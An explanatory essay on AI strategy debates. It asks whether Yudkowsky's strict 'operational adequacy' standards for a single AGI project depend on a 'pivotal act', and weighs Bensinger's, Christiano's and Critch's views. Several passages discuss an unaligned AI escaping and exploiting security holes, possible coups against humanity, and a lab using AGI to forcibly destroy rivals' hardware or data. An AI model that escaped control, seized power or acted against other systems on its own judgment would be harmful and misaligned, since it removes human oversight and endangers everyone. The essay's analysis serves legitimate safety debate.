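# Whether strict standards for a single AGI project depend on a pivotal act

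## What operational adequacy and a pivotal act mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Some of the people most worried about AGI think a badly built one could kill everyone. Alignment work aims to prevent that by getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. If alignment is hard, it matters a great deal who builds the first AGI and how they guard and govern the project.

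Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has argued about this for more than two decades. He uses "operational adequacy" to mean what a project would need before anyone could trust it with AGI, and his requirements are strict. A pivotal act is one large action by one actor that permanently changes humanity's course. In the disputed version, a project uses early AGI to stop every other project from building a dangerous one. A reader might reasonably suspect that anyone who sets such strict requirements expects the project to attempt something like this.

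### The 2017 document

Yudkowsky wrote the list in November 2017 to answer a researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like. Within weeks, MIRI (2017) condensed the list into one sentence of its December fundraising post, added that it knew of no project with all the listed qualities, and promised to say more.

MIRI took four and a half years to say more. A reader eventually asked about the promise in a comment on a follow-up post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that some of the topics were sensitive and that the staff had repeatedly failed to find a wording they were comfortable publishing. In May 2022 he gave up on the rewrite and, with Yudkowsky's agreement, posted the old draft almost unchanged on the forum LessWrong, with reminders of its age throughout. That draft is Yudkowsky (2022), *Six Dimensions of Operational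 Adequacy in AGI Projects*.

Bensinger explained the timing in the comments, saying that MIRI had become less confident about the best path and now put more hope in candid conversation among many people. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares also had more time to share their thinking, because they felt their own alignment research had failed and had stopped concentrating on it. In the same comments, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected even the easier kinds of alignment to prove too hard, and everyone to die. So he was listing conditions for success without predicting that anyone would meet them.

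### Six dimensions and four grades

Yudkowsky grades a project on six dimensions, rating each as token, improving, adequate or excellent. For example, a project with token opsec (operational security, the protection of code, model weights and secrets against theft) does not let strangers wander through the building. A project with improving opsec encrypts its files, has its staff sign non-disclosure agreements and could stop an amateur thief from taking its work. With adequate opsec, a major government could not quietly steal the work without an unusual effort. Excellent opsec means military-grade protection. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could pursue this without making things worse, because whoever can supply that much force is hard to trust with the project.

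| Dimension | What it covers | An adequate project |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Who controls the project, in law and in practice | Everyone up to the board understands how hard and dangerous alignment is, and the board will not object if the technical leaders delete the code |
| Research closure | Keeping ideas, code and results from leaving by publication or ordinary talk | Everyone who holds the core secrets understands why they must stay inside |
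| Opsec | Keeping thieves out, including states | The code runs in a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks, and all staff pass screening like that for a government clearance |
| Common good commitment | What the project would do with its power | Members aim at the good of everyone in the long run, and are humble enough not to carry out every idea that sounds good to them |
| Alignment mindset | How seriously the project takes the danger | The technical lead has the standing to put alignment first, and the team writes down the assumptions its safety rests on and keeps checking them |
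| Resources | Researchers, money and computing power | The project can get things done two years before anyone else |

Closure, which concerns what insiders disclose, is easy to confuse with opsec, which concerns what outsiders can take. A laboratory that publishes nothing but keeps its code on a rented cloud server has closure without opsec.

The standard is so hard to meet mostly because a project needs all six at once. For example, a two-year lead is worse than no lead if the project's board is reckless. In 2017, Yudkowsky thought that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was the obvious candidate for adequate resources, but that it would still need the other five.

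The list already includes the pivotal act, under alignment mindset. Yudkowsky wrote there that an adequate project aims for a minimal AGI, a system with only the capabilities needed for one limited task. He says that task is to keep the next AGI project from destroying the world.

### What counts as a pivotal act

The standard definition is much broader than that. It covers any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and comes from *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky set out many of his terms. "Pivotal" at first included catastrophes, but by late 2021 researchers were using the word only for good events. The entry marks the term as "guarded", which is a request not to stretch it, because people may want to apply it to their favourite projects. For example, someone who wants a grant to study unemployed truck drivers can always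 argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. Each step is possible, but the project would still be only one small influence among thousands.

To illustrate the threshold for a pivotal act, suppose AI development is a deck that someone keeps dealing, in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are fatal ones. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that slows the dealing by 1% is not, and neither is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although everybody should want it.

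On this definition, a pivotal act does not have to stop anybody. One of Arbital's examples is to copy fifty researchers into software and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they have centuries to work on alignment while little time passes outside. Another is to make some humans much smarter than any human so far. Curing cancer does not count. Arbital calls a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies "borderline", which is a little awkward, since such a government looks like a political way to achieve the same safety.

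The argument about adequacy depends on a narrower sense of "pivotal act". In his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky defines it as a large task, done with an AGI, that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is to burn all the GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI systems. An AGI would design tiny self-replicating machines, release them into the open air, and have them melt every GPU on Earth and nothing else.

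Yudkowsky says he would not actually burn the GPUs. The machines would have to find chips in a world full of complicated details, and aligning an AGI well enough to get those details right would be needlessly difficult. He also chose the example because he can disown it. He thinks every act strong enough to work lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people can propose in public without disgrace. When someone is outraged at the idea of burning GPUs, he can reply that he does not advocate it and offers it only as a mild overestimate of how powerful the real act would have to be. He has in mind another act that would be easier to align an AGI to perform and just as unacceptable in public, but he does not say what it is.

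The example is useful for indicating how much power is involved, but not for much else. How much closure and what kind of command a project needs must depend partly on what the project is going to do, and the example is only a placeholder for that.

Meanwhile, people picked up the term faster than they learned its definition. An independent wiki entry, also called *Pivotal act*, opens with an explicit guess that the term might mean something that lets one entity take over the world, or perhaps stops others from doing so. Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, complained in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) that people were using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades.

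One commenter said that a delay can qualify if it comes with a plan for using the time. If that plan would save the world provided humanity survives six years after AGI arrives, then a six-year delay is enough. Without such a plan, the delay has to last until alignment is solved. Another commenter wanted to drop the term "pivotal act" because it splits a continuous range of actions into two categories and encourages heroics, when complex systems mostly become safe through many layers of modest protection. Raemon didn't mind people dropping the term but objected to diluting it, since many helpful-sounding plans together may still not get humanity out of danger.

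The first commenter seems right about delay, and asking what happens when it ends is a useful test. If the race resumes with the same problems unsolved, the delay may have been worth having, but it was not pivotal. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, also wants a large change of course, but in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he objects to getting all of it from one act by one agent.

### MIRI's chain from a good future back to an adequate project

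The fundraising post of 2017 shows how the two ideas fit together. MIRI started from the outcome it wanted, asked how that outcome would most likely come about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do today. The chain runs:

1. Humanity reaches a good long-run future. MIRI claimed to know very little about what that looks like, and expected anyone who rushed to lock in a version of it to make catastrophic mistakes.
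2. To avoid the rush, humanity needs a stable period, in which nobody can destroy the world with AGI and people have time to improve their judgement and solve the full alignment problem.
3. Before that, the acute risk period must end. This is the time during which someone could build an AGI that destroys humanity and nothing yet prevents it.
4. Ending it takes some technology powerful enough to do so.
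5. The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is to have early AGI systems carry out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.
6. For this, developers need a minimal aligned AGI.
7. Building one takes an operationally adequate project with a technological lead, whose developers understand what each part of their system is doing and why the parts are safe together.
8. For that understanding to be possible, researchers have to steer early towards kinds of AGI that people can understand and align.

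Bensinger's *Two clarifications* corrects two misreadings. The chain was MIRI's account of what it would be least surprised to see in a world where things went well, though some readers took it for MIRI's own plan. MIRI's own research was aimed at the last step. MIRI used "minimal aligned" to mean a system with as much safety work as possible and as few capabilities as possible, because each added capability also has to be aligned and can fail. Other readers took the phrase to mean "minimally aligned", as if developers could do a little safety work on a weak system and switch it on.

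In the comments under Yudkowsky's document, Bensinger compares the limited task that would end the acute risk period to having an AGI safely and reliably put two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate. The strawberry task would take superhuman engineering but only a little knowledge of human values. He thinks the two tasks are similar in kind and about equally hard, and that giving an AGI the whole human future to look after is far harder. Doing the limited task first gives humanity the option of waiting before it tries the harder one.

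Mitchell Porter, a commenter, called this a plan to take over the world, install a benevolent interim regime and work out the rest later. Bensinger thought it misleading to call this taking over the world, since the operators would not be taking something for themselves at everyone else's expense. But he agreed that the transition would carry serious risks and moral hazards whoever ran it, including a government. He preferred facing those risks to letting AGI spread unchecked, and said he had not heard a plausible third option.

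Adequacy comes in at step seven, only as a means. A project needs secrecy and a long lead to build the minimal AGI, which produces the technology that ends the acute risk period. The post doesn't use the term "pivotal act", but MIRI's summary of the most likely path to success describes one, since it has an adequate project ending the acute risk period with the help of AI.

Some steps in the chain are weaker than others. MIRI expected the technology in step four to be necessary, but called AGI only the most likely way to get it soon enough. In a footnote, MIRI allows for other, less probable paths to a good outcome that still deserve some of the world's effort. So even if one accepts the whole chain, an adequate project is the most promising path but not the only one. MIRI's stated reason for the lead is that the project must be able to spend substantial time on safety measures. Anyone building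 a system that could kill everybody would seem to need that time, whether or not they meant to stop their rivals afterwards.

The dependence claim is the objection that the demands for operational adequacy make sense only if some project must carry out a pivotal act. It raises the questions of whether anyone must carry out such an act and, if not, whether the demands still apply.

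## The case for one closed project that stops all rivals

Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act begins with how long only a few actors will have AGI. He expects this period to last between three months and two years once developers can build AGI and scale it up to a dangerous level. During that time, those actors could agree to keep their systems below the level at which they would kill everyone. Afterwards, too many people will have the technology for such an agreement to hold. This scenario is his best case, and it assumes that many other social problems have already gone away. Bensinger quoted the estimate in the comments under Yudkowsky's document and added that aligning your own AGI is pointless if someone else builds an unaligned one a few months later and kills everyone.

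### Why restraint by the leaders runs out

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that weaker and weaker actors, with less and less of the world's computing power, become able to build AGI because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. He guesses that within two years of the first actor becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay this. To prevent it, the whole world would have to stop improving both computer hardware and software.

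Yudkowsky was more concrete in a September 2021 group chat, later published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He expected DeepMind to build AGI first and, if nobody stole the code, another developer to follow within about a year. If that developer was Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, he could imagine it holding back too. But within two years the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal from one another, and he did not see how the world could survive that. The names date from 2021 and the order may well be wrong, but the argument only requires that one of the groups be reckless.

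One participant said this sounded like a coordination problem, since humanity was failing to agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing and made its powerful computers in a single hidden base, but that Earth would never do this. He thought that at any plausible level of cooperation, the few leaders would still have to align a powerful system within about two years, which would be too hard.

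People who accept the danger can still dispute the number of years. A commenter on Soares (2022), *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, argued that states might reach an agreement before anyone deploys AGI. Dangerous technologies usually come within reach of major states first, then smaller states and large companies, and much later individuals, so the major states could make a deal first and then restrict everyone else. The commenter pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention went from a British proposal in 1968 to signing in 1972, and that New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, took about two years.

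Bensinger answered that no government was then a major player in advanced AI research. He also expected scientists to be unable to keep up with AI very soon after it first matched the best of them. Go programs went from being unable to beat any professional to being unbeatable by professionals in less than a year. He thought humanity could survive if it had one year or five, but not if it spent decades building new international institutions.

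The treaties are weaker evidence for the commenter's view than they first seem. By the commenter's own account, strategists had largely worked out the ideas behind nuclear deterrence by about 1960, twelve years before the 1972 agreement. States can apparently sign an agreement within five years if the thinking is done beforehand. That is a reason to do the thinking now, but it hardly shows that two years would be enough.

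### Why a weak system would not be enough

If the time limit is real, somebody has to act before it expires, and Yudkowsky thinks they will need a powerful AGI to do so. He argues that if people could stop every dangerous AI project without one, they could do it today. They can't, because the other projects don't want to stop and are run by people about as capable as those who want to stop them. So whoever does it will need a system that can come up with things no human was close to working out, and they couldn't rely on such a system being too weak to do harm.

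In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky mocks the alternatives. He thinks setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to provide scientifically literate arguments about everything would be cool but would not stop the next laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He adds that if all you want is an object that does nothing dangerous, you could use a sponge.

Participants in the 2021 discussion looked for a middle option. One suggested using AI only on well-specified problems and having people approve an action only if they understand why it is good, rejecting anything strange even when it seems to work. Yudkowsky said that AI that weak can do many things, such as generate pictures of cats, but can't be used to save the world. He thought that would take something like a system that designs tiny protein machines, and that nobody can look at a DNA sequence and reliably foresee everything the resulting protein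 will do. A participant then proposed reaching the same designs more slowly, by automating only the steps that people know how to check. Yudkowsky replied that China would end the world with code stolen from DeepMind while the slow method was still about fifty years of ordinary research away from delivering anything.

A system that can perform the act could therefore also kill everyone. Yudkowsky compares this to driving, where any method that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wanted that. The operators therefore depend on a design that keeps the system from using abilities it has, much as a nuclear reactor depends on its design to keep it from melting down. They also can't practise burning all the GPUs over many attempts, because people would notice the first failure. Given these difficulties, Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success and would accept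 an AGI that did the job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Bensinger notes in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* that the difficulty of alignment depends on the difficulty of the task, which depends on what it takes to end the acute risk period. The argument therefore depends heavily on how large the pivotal act must be, and finding a smaller act that still works would make alignment easier.

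Bensinger has looked for smaller acts himself. In the comments under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests a variant of Arbital's example of researchers copied into software, in which the copies would monitor AGI projects worldwide and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, without destroying property on a mass scale. In a comment on Yudkowsky's document, he describes a system that is only slightly smarter than people, thinks only about one small volume of space, and wants to build one particular machine there. It would not think about its operators, so it would be much easier to switch off.

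Another commenter, John Wentworth, replied that a system that optimises one cubic metre very hard and ignores everything outside it might release as much heat as a nuclear weapon. Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening if the system were as smart as physics allows. He thought people could watch a weaker system for side effects and put the cube in Antarctica or on the Moon. He had a hunch that the ability to build such a system would take humanity 80% of the way to saving the world, though he hoped nobody would have to rely on the hunch.

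The weakest part of the argument is the step from "people can't do this today" to "people can't do this without AGI", which assumes that the opposition won't change. The commenter who argued for treaties compared 2022 to early 1962, before AI's equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. A bad enough scare might make governments willing to do things they now refuse to consider. When someone raised this in the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky thought fear might gain three months or perhaps two years, and that officials might treat it as a reason to get their own AGI first. This is a prediction about politics, on which he is much less of an authority than on the technical problem. Critch and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano go further and deny that safety has to come from a single act.

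### The year in which a leak is fatal

Yudkowsky expects a period of at least a year when the leading project can't align its system well enough for even a minimal pivotal act, but anyone who removed the safeguards could use the system to destroy the world. He imagines an AGI that becomes more capable when given more computing power. Its operators limit that power because they know they couldn't control a more capable system. A thief who doesn't know or believe this could raise the limit.

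The demand for opsec comes from the danger that someone will steal the code and run it. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky supposes that the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all steal a copy. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France passes its copy to three French companies, and everybody dies. Security that keeps out criminals would be useless against these thieves because they are states, and one careless state is enough to cause the disaster. Yudkowsky wonders whether national security officials could convince their foreign counterparts that stealing AGI code and running it is as bad as launching every nuclear missile, but he is not sure anyone could do this in practice. Even the fear of theft is dangerous, because builders who expect rivals to have a copy soon may push their own system too far too early.

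Closure deals with a slower kind of leak, in which a rival learns only the ideas and still has to write the code. Yudkowsky estimates that leaked ideas would let others build an unaligned system with about a tenth of the labour, because they would not have to search for what works and could leave out the safety work.

He also thinks a project has to close years before it has anything obviously dangerous to hide. If it waits until everyone can see that the system will scale to AGI, nearly all the ingredients are already public. Another group then needs about three more months, and further groups follow. Even if the first three hold back, the fourth won't. He describes the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up by publishing. A quiet internal result uses up little of it. Announcing the result uses up more, as does each further step of publishing a paper, the code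 and the trained model, and unfortunately each step also brings the researcher more prestige.

Yudkowsky thought it futile to ask everyone to act against their own interests. He wanted laboratories, DeepMind in particular, to let researchers keep discoveries to themselves without losing salary or promotions. He also wanted secrets shared only with employees who needed them for their work, because if 150 employees know an idea, some will chat about it over a beer with outsiders present, and people of doubtful loyalty will copy the files once things visibly start to go wrong. He would have liked to work at such a place, perhaps with five vetted people whose results stayed hidden from the rest of the organisation. As far as he could tell, nobody was able to run a sizeable closed project with trustworthy staff.

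The argument about stolen code is stronger than the one about leaked ideas. Anyone with a stolen system and enough computers can run it, whatever made it hard to build. Leaked ideas matter much less if rivals are short of hardware rather than ideas. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity systems need to generalise, and by how well they improve with more computing power. If he is right, there may be fewer valuable ideas to keep secret than he assumed in 2017.

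### Why careful builders need a lead

Yudkowsky thinks that even if alignment is possible, the work will take time. Bensinger, under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, expects projects that care about safety to be much slower than projects that don't, so if both started at the same point, the careless project would finish first. Yudkowsky's document sets two years as adequate, but he expects the few leaders to have at most two years before too many others catch up, so even an adequate project would have no time to spare.

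Bensinger concludes that people should treat delay very differently depending on who is delayed. He would gladly slow the whole field down before anyone has AGI. But once a careful project is building, aligning and deploying its system, any unnecessary step seems suicidal to him, because the project may finish too late or cut corners to make up the time. He distinguishes actions that are unlikely to cause harm from actions that are unlikely to be followed by harm. For example, when the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that bad tests could cause, but the shortage of tests harmed far more people.

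Closure and opsec also slow a project down, which reduces its lead over rivals. Researchers who can't talk to the team next door will repeat its mistakes, and servers without a network connection are harder to work with. Yudkowsky can justify advising these measures because he thinks a leak in the dangerous year would kill everyone. Someone who thought a leak would only help a competitor should accept weaker security to keep more of the lead.

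### What the operators could forbid

Suppose a project gets through the dangerous year and aligns a minimal AGI. Yudkowsky expects this first aligned system to be too weak for its operators to safely let everyone else run AGI freely. Somebody must be able to stop others from running it, and at that point only the operators can, so they hold a central veto over everyone even if they never wanted to govern anybody.

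He demands a commitment to the common good because of this veto. A project with perfect secrecy and a long lead could still use its veto to benefit its shareholders or its own country. It could also mean well but be far too sure of itself. If the first system were strong and well aligned enough for everyone to use AGI safely, the developers' motives would matter less because they would not need to veto anything.

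The document's standard for an adequate project does not require full centralisation, since such a project still has rivals, who are two years behind. Yudkowsky reserves the grade of "excellent" for a world where much of the research community recognises a single project as the one good people join and thinks it unwise to compete with it. He thought creating such a project with trustworthy leaders would be extremely difficult, and that failed attempts might create worse competitors.

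A single global Manhattan Project would be better still in principle. Nobody would be racing it, so it could spend ten extra years on alignment. Yudkowsky calls this unrealistic and warns against trying to create it, because the attempt would only produce a more dangerous competitor under untrustworthy leaders. In 2021, he said that public fear of AI might lead to a government project, which he thought would be more hopeless than DeepMind and harder to improve. Soares agrees that people can't get all the relevant work into one global project, though he supports more modest attempts at coordination.

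The case requires one project to stop all others, which may resent it. No public body would have chosen the project's operators, who would hold this veto because their laboratory built AGI first.

### Whether a few people should have so much control

Soares says people often ask him whether a small part of humanity should have so much control over the future. He would prefer a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. Since there isn't one, the job falls to whoever happens to be in a position to do it, and he doubts a committee would do it well. But he thinks it would be deeply wrong for those few people to decide how the future goes.

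In his solution, as in MIRI's chain, the operators should first end the acute risk period and then hand the larger question to some process that leaves room for moral progress. It would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to fix their morals permanently 2,000 years ago, and he sees no reason to think better of present-day morals. This applies equally to the opinions of the operators, their company and their nation. He also rejects an immediate binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future, because it would lock in today's mistakes just as firmly.

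Soares is optimistic about the handover if somebody solves alignment first. Researchers have already made some progress on how to pass the decision on without influencing it. He also says that people who solve alignment will have shown unusual competence and sanity, and he expects them to be more willing than most to give up the power they gained.

That last argument is not very convincing. The alignment researchers Soares vouches for may well be modest about their own values, but they would be working for directors, investors or ministers who could give them orders. Yudkowsky lists trustworthy command separately from alignment mindset, which he would have no reason to do if technical success guaranteed good leadership. Soares gives decent operators sensible advice about what to do with the veto, but he says much less about how to ensure that the operators are decent. The demands about command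 and the common good are meant to ensure that. Anyone who worries about control by a few therefore has a good reason to insist on those demands, and a reason to look for a plan without a veto.

### Whether a regime that polices AGI could last

Mitchell Porter doubted that even well-meaning operators could keep the world safe for long. Commenting on Yudkowsky's document, he asked how anyone would prevent the whole world from building unsafe AGI during the stable period. Yudkowsky offered a version of his usual placeholder, in which an AGI melts every computing cluster with more than four GPUs. Porter replied that this couldn't work forever, because people can compute in other ways. He also expected great temptations to use the AGI for purposes unrelated to stopping other AGIs. He thought that whoever held it would become a kind of world government, and that this arrangement would be unstable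 even if the holder were the US National Security Agency or the UN Security Council.

Porter preferred to work on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. If researchers worked out the theory and spread it widely before anyone built AGI, whoever built AGI first would already know what to do. He expected AI to help with the theory, so the work might not take long.

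Bensinger answered that the limited act would allow waiting without requiring it. If CEV is easy, the operators can stop all dangerous projects, finish CEV soon afterwards and run it. If CEV takes decades of experience with working AGIs, as he expected, humanity needs those decades. He put most of his probability on AGI arriving in something like eight or twenty-five years. He also pointed out that rushing straight to CEV takes control of the world just as much as the limited act does, and leaves less time to think about where to go. Yudkowsky was blunter about adding CEV to the first attempt, saying "There's zero room, there is negative room".

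Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, questioned whether the limited task is easier, because an agent's goals may have a fairly short mathematical description, while the "undesirable" in "do this without undesirable side effects" is very complex to define. Bensinger conceded that she might be right about the difficulty, but he didn't think anyone could get CEV running within a few months or years of the first AGI. He also thought an almost correct CEV carried a far greater risk of creating terrible suffering than an almost correct machine for a limited task.

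Bensinger has a good answer about how long CEV will take, but he is less persuasive about temptation. He told Porter that he shared Porter's pessimism about any group that would give in to temptation with the whole future at stake, which amounts to saying that the wrong group must not be in that position. He also said that even someone who doesn't think humanity will need to wait shouldn't object to having the option. But only the operators would have that option, and everyone else would have to live with how they used it. Porter was not persuaded that anyone could safely stop the world in this way, and wrote that things were already as stable as they would ever be.

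## The case that no single act is needed

Christiano and Critch both reject the idea that one project should use its AGI to stop all the others. Christiano thinks humanity can get through the dangerous period without this, while Critch thinks a project does harm just by planning to do it, long before anyone could carry it out.

### How aligned systems could reduce the risk together

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) responds to *AGI Ruin* and begins by conceding much of it. Christiano thinks powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that people may still be arguing about whether the danger is real when it arrives. He calls "don't build powerful AI" a difficult policy problem, since countries have often failed at this kind of cooperation even when the stakes were obvious and they had less to gain by cheating.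 In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of meeting such a challenge, and COVID-19 made him less confident, so his case doesn't depend on much faith in governments.

The case rests on what aligned AI systems could do before anyone has overwhelming power. They could advance alignment research, which gives the next developers better methods. They could demonstrate the danger of unaligned AI convincingly enough that people act on it. They could also consume the "free energy" that an unaligned system might otherwise use to grow explosively. Christiano thinks these contributions could greatly reduce the risk without any one of them being pivotal.

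The free energy is whatever a newly powerful system could easily exploit because nobody else has done so yet. For example, an unaligned AI that escapes into a world like today's might find thousands of unpatched security holes and plenty of profitable work that no machine does yet. If aligned systems have already patched the holes and taken on the work, the unaligned AI has much less to exploit. In an earlier exchange with Bensinger, Christiano said he wanted aligned AI to run factories, write software and manage militaries about as well as unaligned AI could, so that most of humanity could compete successfully with a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. He also wanted it to help laboratories negotiate and enforce agreements.

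A commenter in that exchange argued that gradual progress would make a pivotal act harder. If each generation of powerful AI arrives in a world that slightly weaker AI has already shaped, the easy gains will be gone for everyone, including a careful project that hopes to stop its rivals. That project would need a system about as capable as the best unaligned ones to get anything done.

All this assumes that AI becomes very useful before it becomes deadly. Yudkowsky disagrees, saying that a system weak enough to be safe is too weak to help. Christiano expects AI to propose ideas, find problems with them and suggest repairs well before it can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time it can double that pace, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. He also expects that before any system can build the tiny machines in Yudkowsky's scenarios, earlier systems will have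 either transformed research or killed people in more mundane ways. And he thinks people could probably check what an AI proposes, because in almost every field checking work is much easier than producing it.

One commenter asked why AI's help would go to alignment, since an AI half as capable as the one that ends the world might just make the fatal one arrive sooner. Christiano replied that AI could automate his own job as well as the jobs of people who make AI more capable. He said he didn't need AI to favour alignment, only to speed up good developments as much as dangerous ones.

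Speeding up alignment research and AI research equally helps only if alignment would have kept up anyway, because it doesn't change which finishes first. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is far behind. The speedup may not even be equal, since Kosoy points out that researchers can probably specify goals for AI research, and so produce training data for it, much more easily than for alignment research.

### Whether equal strength is enough

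Bensinger thinks somebody would have to carry out a pivotal act immediately even if, five years after the invention of AGI, the best aligned systems were exactly as powerful as the best unaligned ones, because equal strength doesn't protect the defender when attack is easier than defence. Without such an act, everyone would be relying on the unaligned systems not finding a way to kill all humans.

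Christiano replied that one could say the same of terrorists, who also "just happen not to be able to" kill everyone. He expects the danger from new technology to grow gradually and people to respond as they go, building defences against particular weapons while states pass laws and sign treaties to restrict access. If narrow agreements stop working, states need broader ones, perhaps eventually a strong world government. He agrees with Bensinger that the world will need much stronger coordination at some point, but he doesn't think an AI laboratory is more likely to bring it about by taking over the world than states are by gradual political change or conflict.

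Christiano also thinks Bensinger counts the time wrongly. If machines are doing most of the science by 2045, at ten times the speed or more, the next two years could contain decades' worth of thinking and acting. Christiano calls this subjective time, and he expects five calendar years after AI transforms the world to contain many subjective millennia. Humanity might therefore solve problems by 2047 that it had not solved by 2045.

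This answer is stronger where AI does the work than where people do. An AI can draft a thousand versions of a treaty overnight, but a government still has to decide whether to trust the other side, and voters may need much longer to accept a world government. To get the full benefit of subjective time, people would have to let their AI systems negotiate and decide for them. Christiano says this only counts if the systems represent human interests well, so the answer depends on much of what alignment researchers have yet to achieve.

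None of Christiano's proposals is a pivotal act by Arbital's strict definition, because better alignment methods and a frightening demonstration are each only one influence among many. He could accept this, but he does need the contributions together to be enough in time.

A later essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), similarly looks for intermediate milestones that would improve safety research, risk evaluation, and the ability to hold back AI capabilities. A reader suggested adding an endgame, a state in which the risk is negligible either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. It is fair to ask Christiano for an endgame too. Greatly reducing the risk is worth doing, but if a 5% risk remains each year, humanity has about a 40% chance of succumbing within a decade.

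### How states would see such a project

Christiano also objects that many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses involve a laboratory with enough force to dictate a new world order, even if it uses that force only for something limited, such as keeping powerful computers away from people who might misuse them. He thinks existing states would correctly see this as a threat to their existence and respond more strongly than Yudkowsky expects, and that an AI developer would find it much harder to take over the world in secret.

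Christiano also uses Yudkowsky's pessimism to argue against the plan. He concedes that restricting dangerous AI by ordinary political means would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks it is much more likely than survival is on Yudkowsky's estimates. He argues that anyone who still prefers overwhelming force, with its enormous risk of misalignment, must be extremely confident in their political predictions. He says that someone who knew far more about government than he does might be justified in that confidence, but that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to know that much.

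A plan that is unlikely to work can still have better odds than the alternative. The comparison is fair but limited, and Yudkowsky might reply that both probabilities are tiny and that restrictions would only gain a few years.

A commenter on Critch's first post about pivotal acts asked what the successful team should do the day after it melts the GPUs. The commenter argued that every government would then consider the team an enemy and, unless the team could defend itself, would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories and carry on racing, with more hostility than before. So the team would need an AI that could defeat every military on Earth, and the team would probably then have to govern. The commenter doubted that such an AI would be much easier to align than one that could safely look after everything.

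Another commenter agreed that melting the GPUs once would not be pivotal, since someone would also have to stop people from making more. Perhaps an AGI could use propaganda to avoid a war, or release machines that keep destroying GPUs and are very hard to get rid of. The first commenter expected people to design chips that the machines wouldn't recognise as GPUs.

This matters because Yudkowsky's plan relies on the task being limited. If stopping rivals once also means holding off their governments for years, the task is much bigger, and aligning an AGI to do it is harder. The plan's defenders need an act that has lasting effects but is still limited enough that they can align an AGI to do it. One candidate in the exchange was to copy aligned people into software and let them think for 1,000 subjective years. The sceptical commenter thought this might work, but noted that an AI good enough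 at neuroscience to do it would have to be fairly general. Someone else raised the usual objection that anyone able to run such copies would already have AI beyond human ability.

### The step that Critch rejects

Critch's target is a particular argument, which he says he has heard from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to develop AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to keep running, one of them will probably develop an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
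3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the others' hardware, such as drones carrying small electromagnetic pulse charges.

Critch accepts the first claim, and accepts the second with "the group allows" changed to "the world allows". The conclusion doesn't follow, because it assumes that the developer has to do everything itself. Before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who have no stake in the company and didn't believe such things were possible. Those outsiders can then help with regulation, so the company doesn't have to impose its own solution by force at the last minute.

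He is right about the logic, but Yudkowsky can add the premise that the rest of the world won't act in time. The argument then holds, at least if the group's AGI can do what is needed, and the dispute becomes about how governments will respond when someone shows them something frightening.

Wentworth thought scary demonstrations and ideas for regulation would do very little. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. By 2022 the world had plenty of both, but it had not banned the research. This should have been an easier case than AI, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and nobody stands to make a fortune from it.

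One reply was that viruses mostly threaten individuals, while a convincing demonstration that AI could overthrow a government would threaten the state itself, and states try hard to survive. Someone else pointed out that COVID-19 had put great stress on the politics and economies of both the United States and China. The first reply is somewhat persuasive, because governments do treat a coup differently from a disease. But a demonstration that AI can overthrow governments may also tempt a government to acquire such AI.

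### Why the intention itself does harm

Critch's main objection would apply even if the pivotal act worked. He asks the reader to imagine an institution in 2022 that plans to shut down every other AGI project by force. He means hacking into rivals' computers and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flooding the media with automated campaigns to get them closed, or threatening to do such things unless they stop.

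The project has to hire people who can tolerate this plan. Other organisations would find them hard to work with, so the project would lose possible allies. As it grew, its staff would stop knowing one another well, and a new employee with ordinary opinions might look like a potential traitor. If the team did get a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut the project down or defend themselves. Critch thinks it would then be hard to stop the team from doing something rash.

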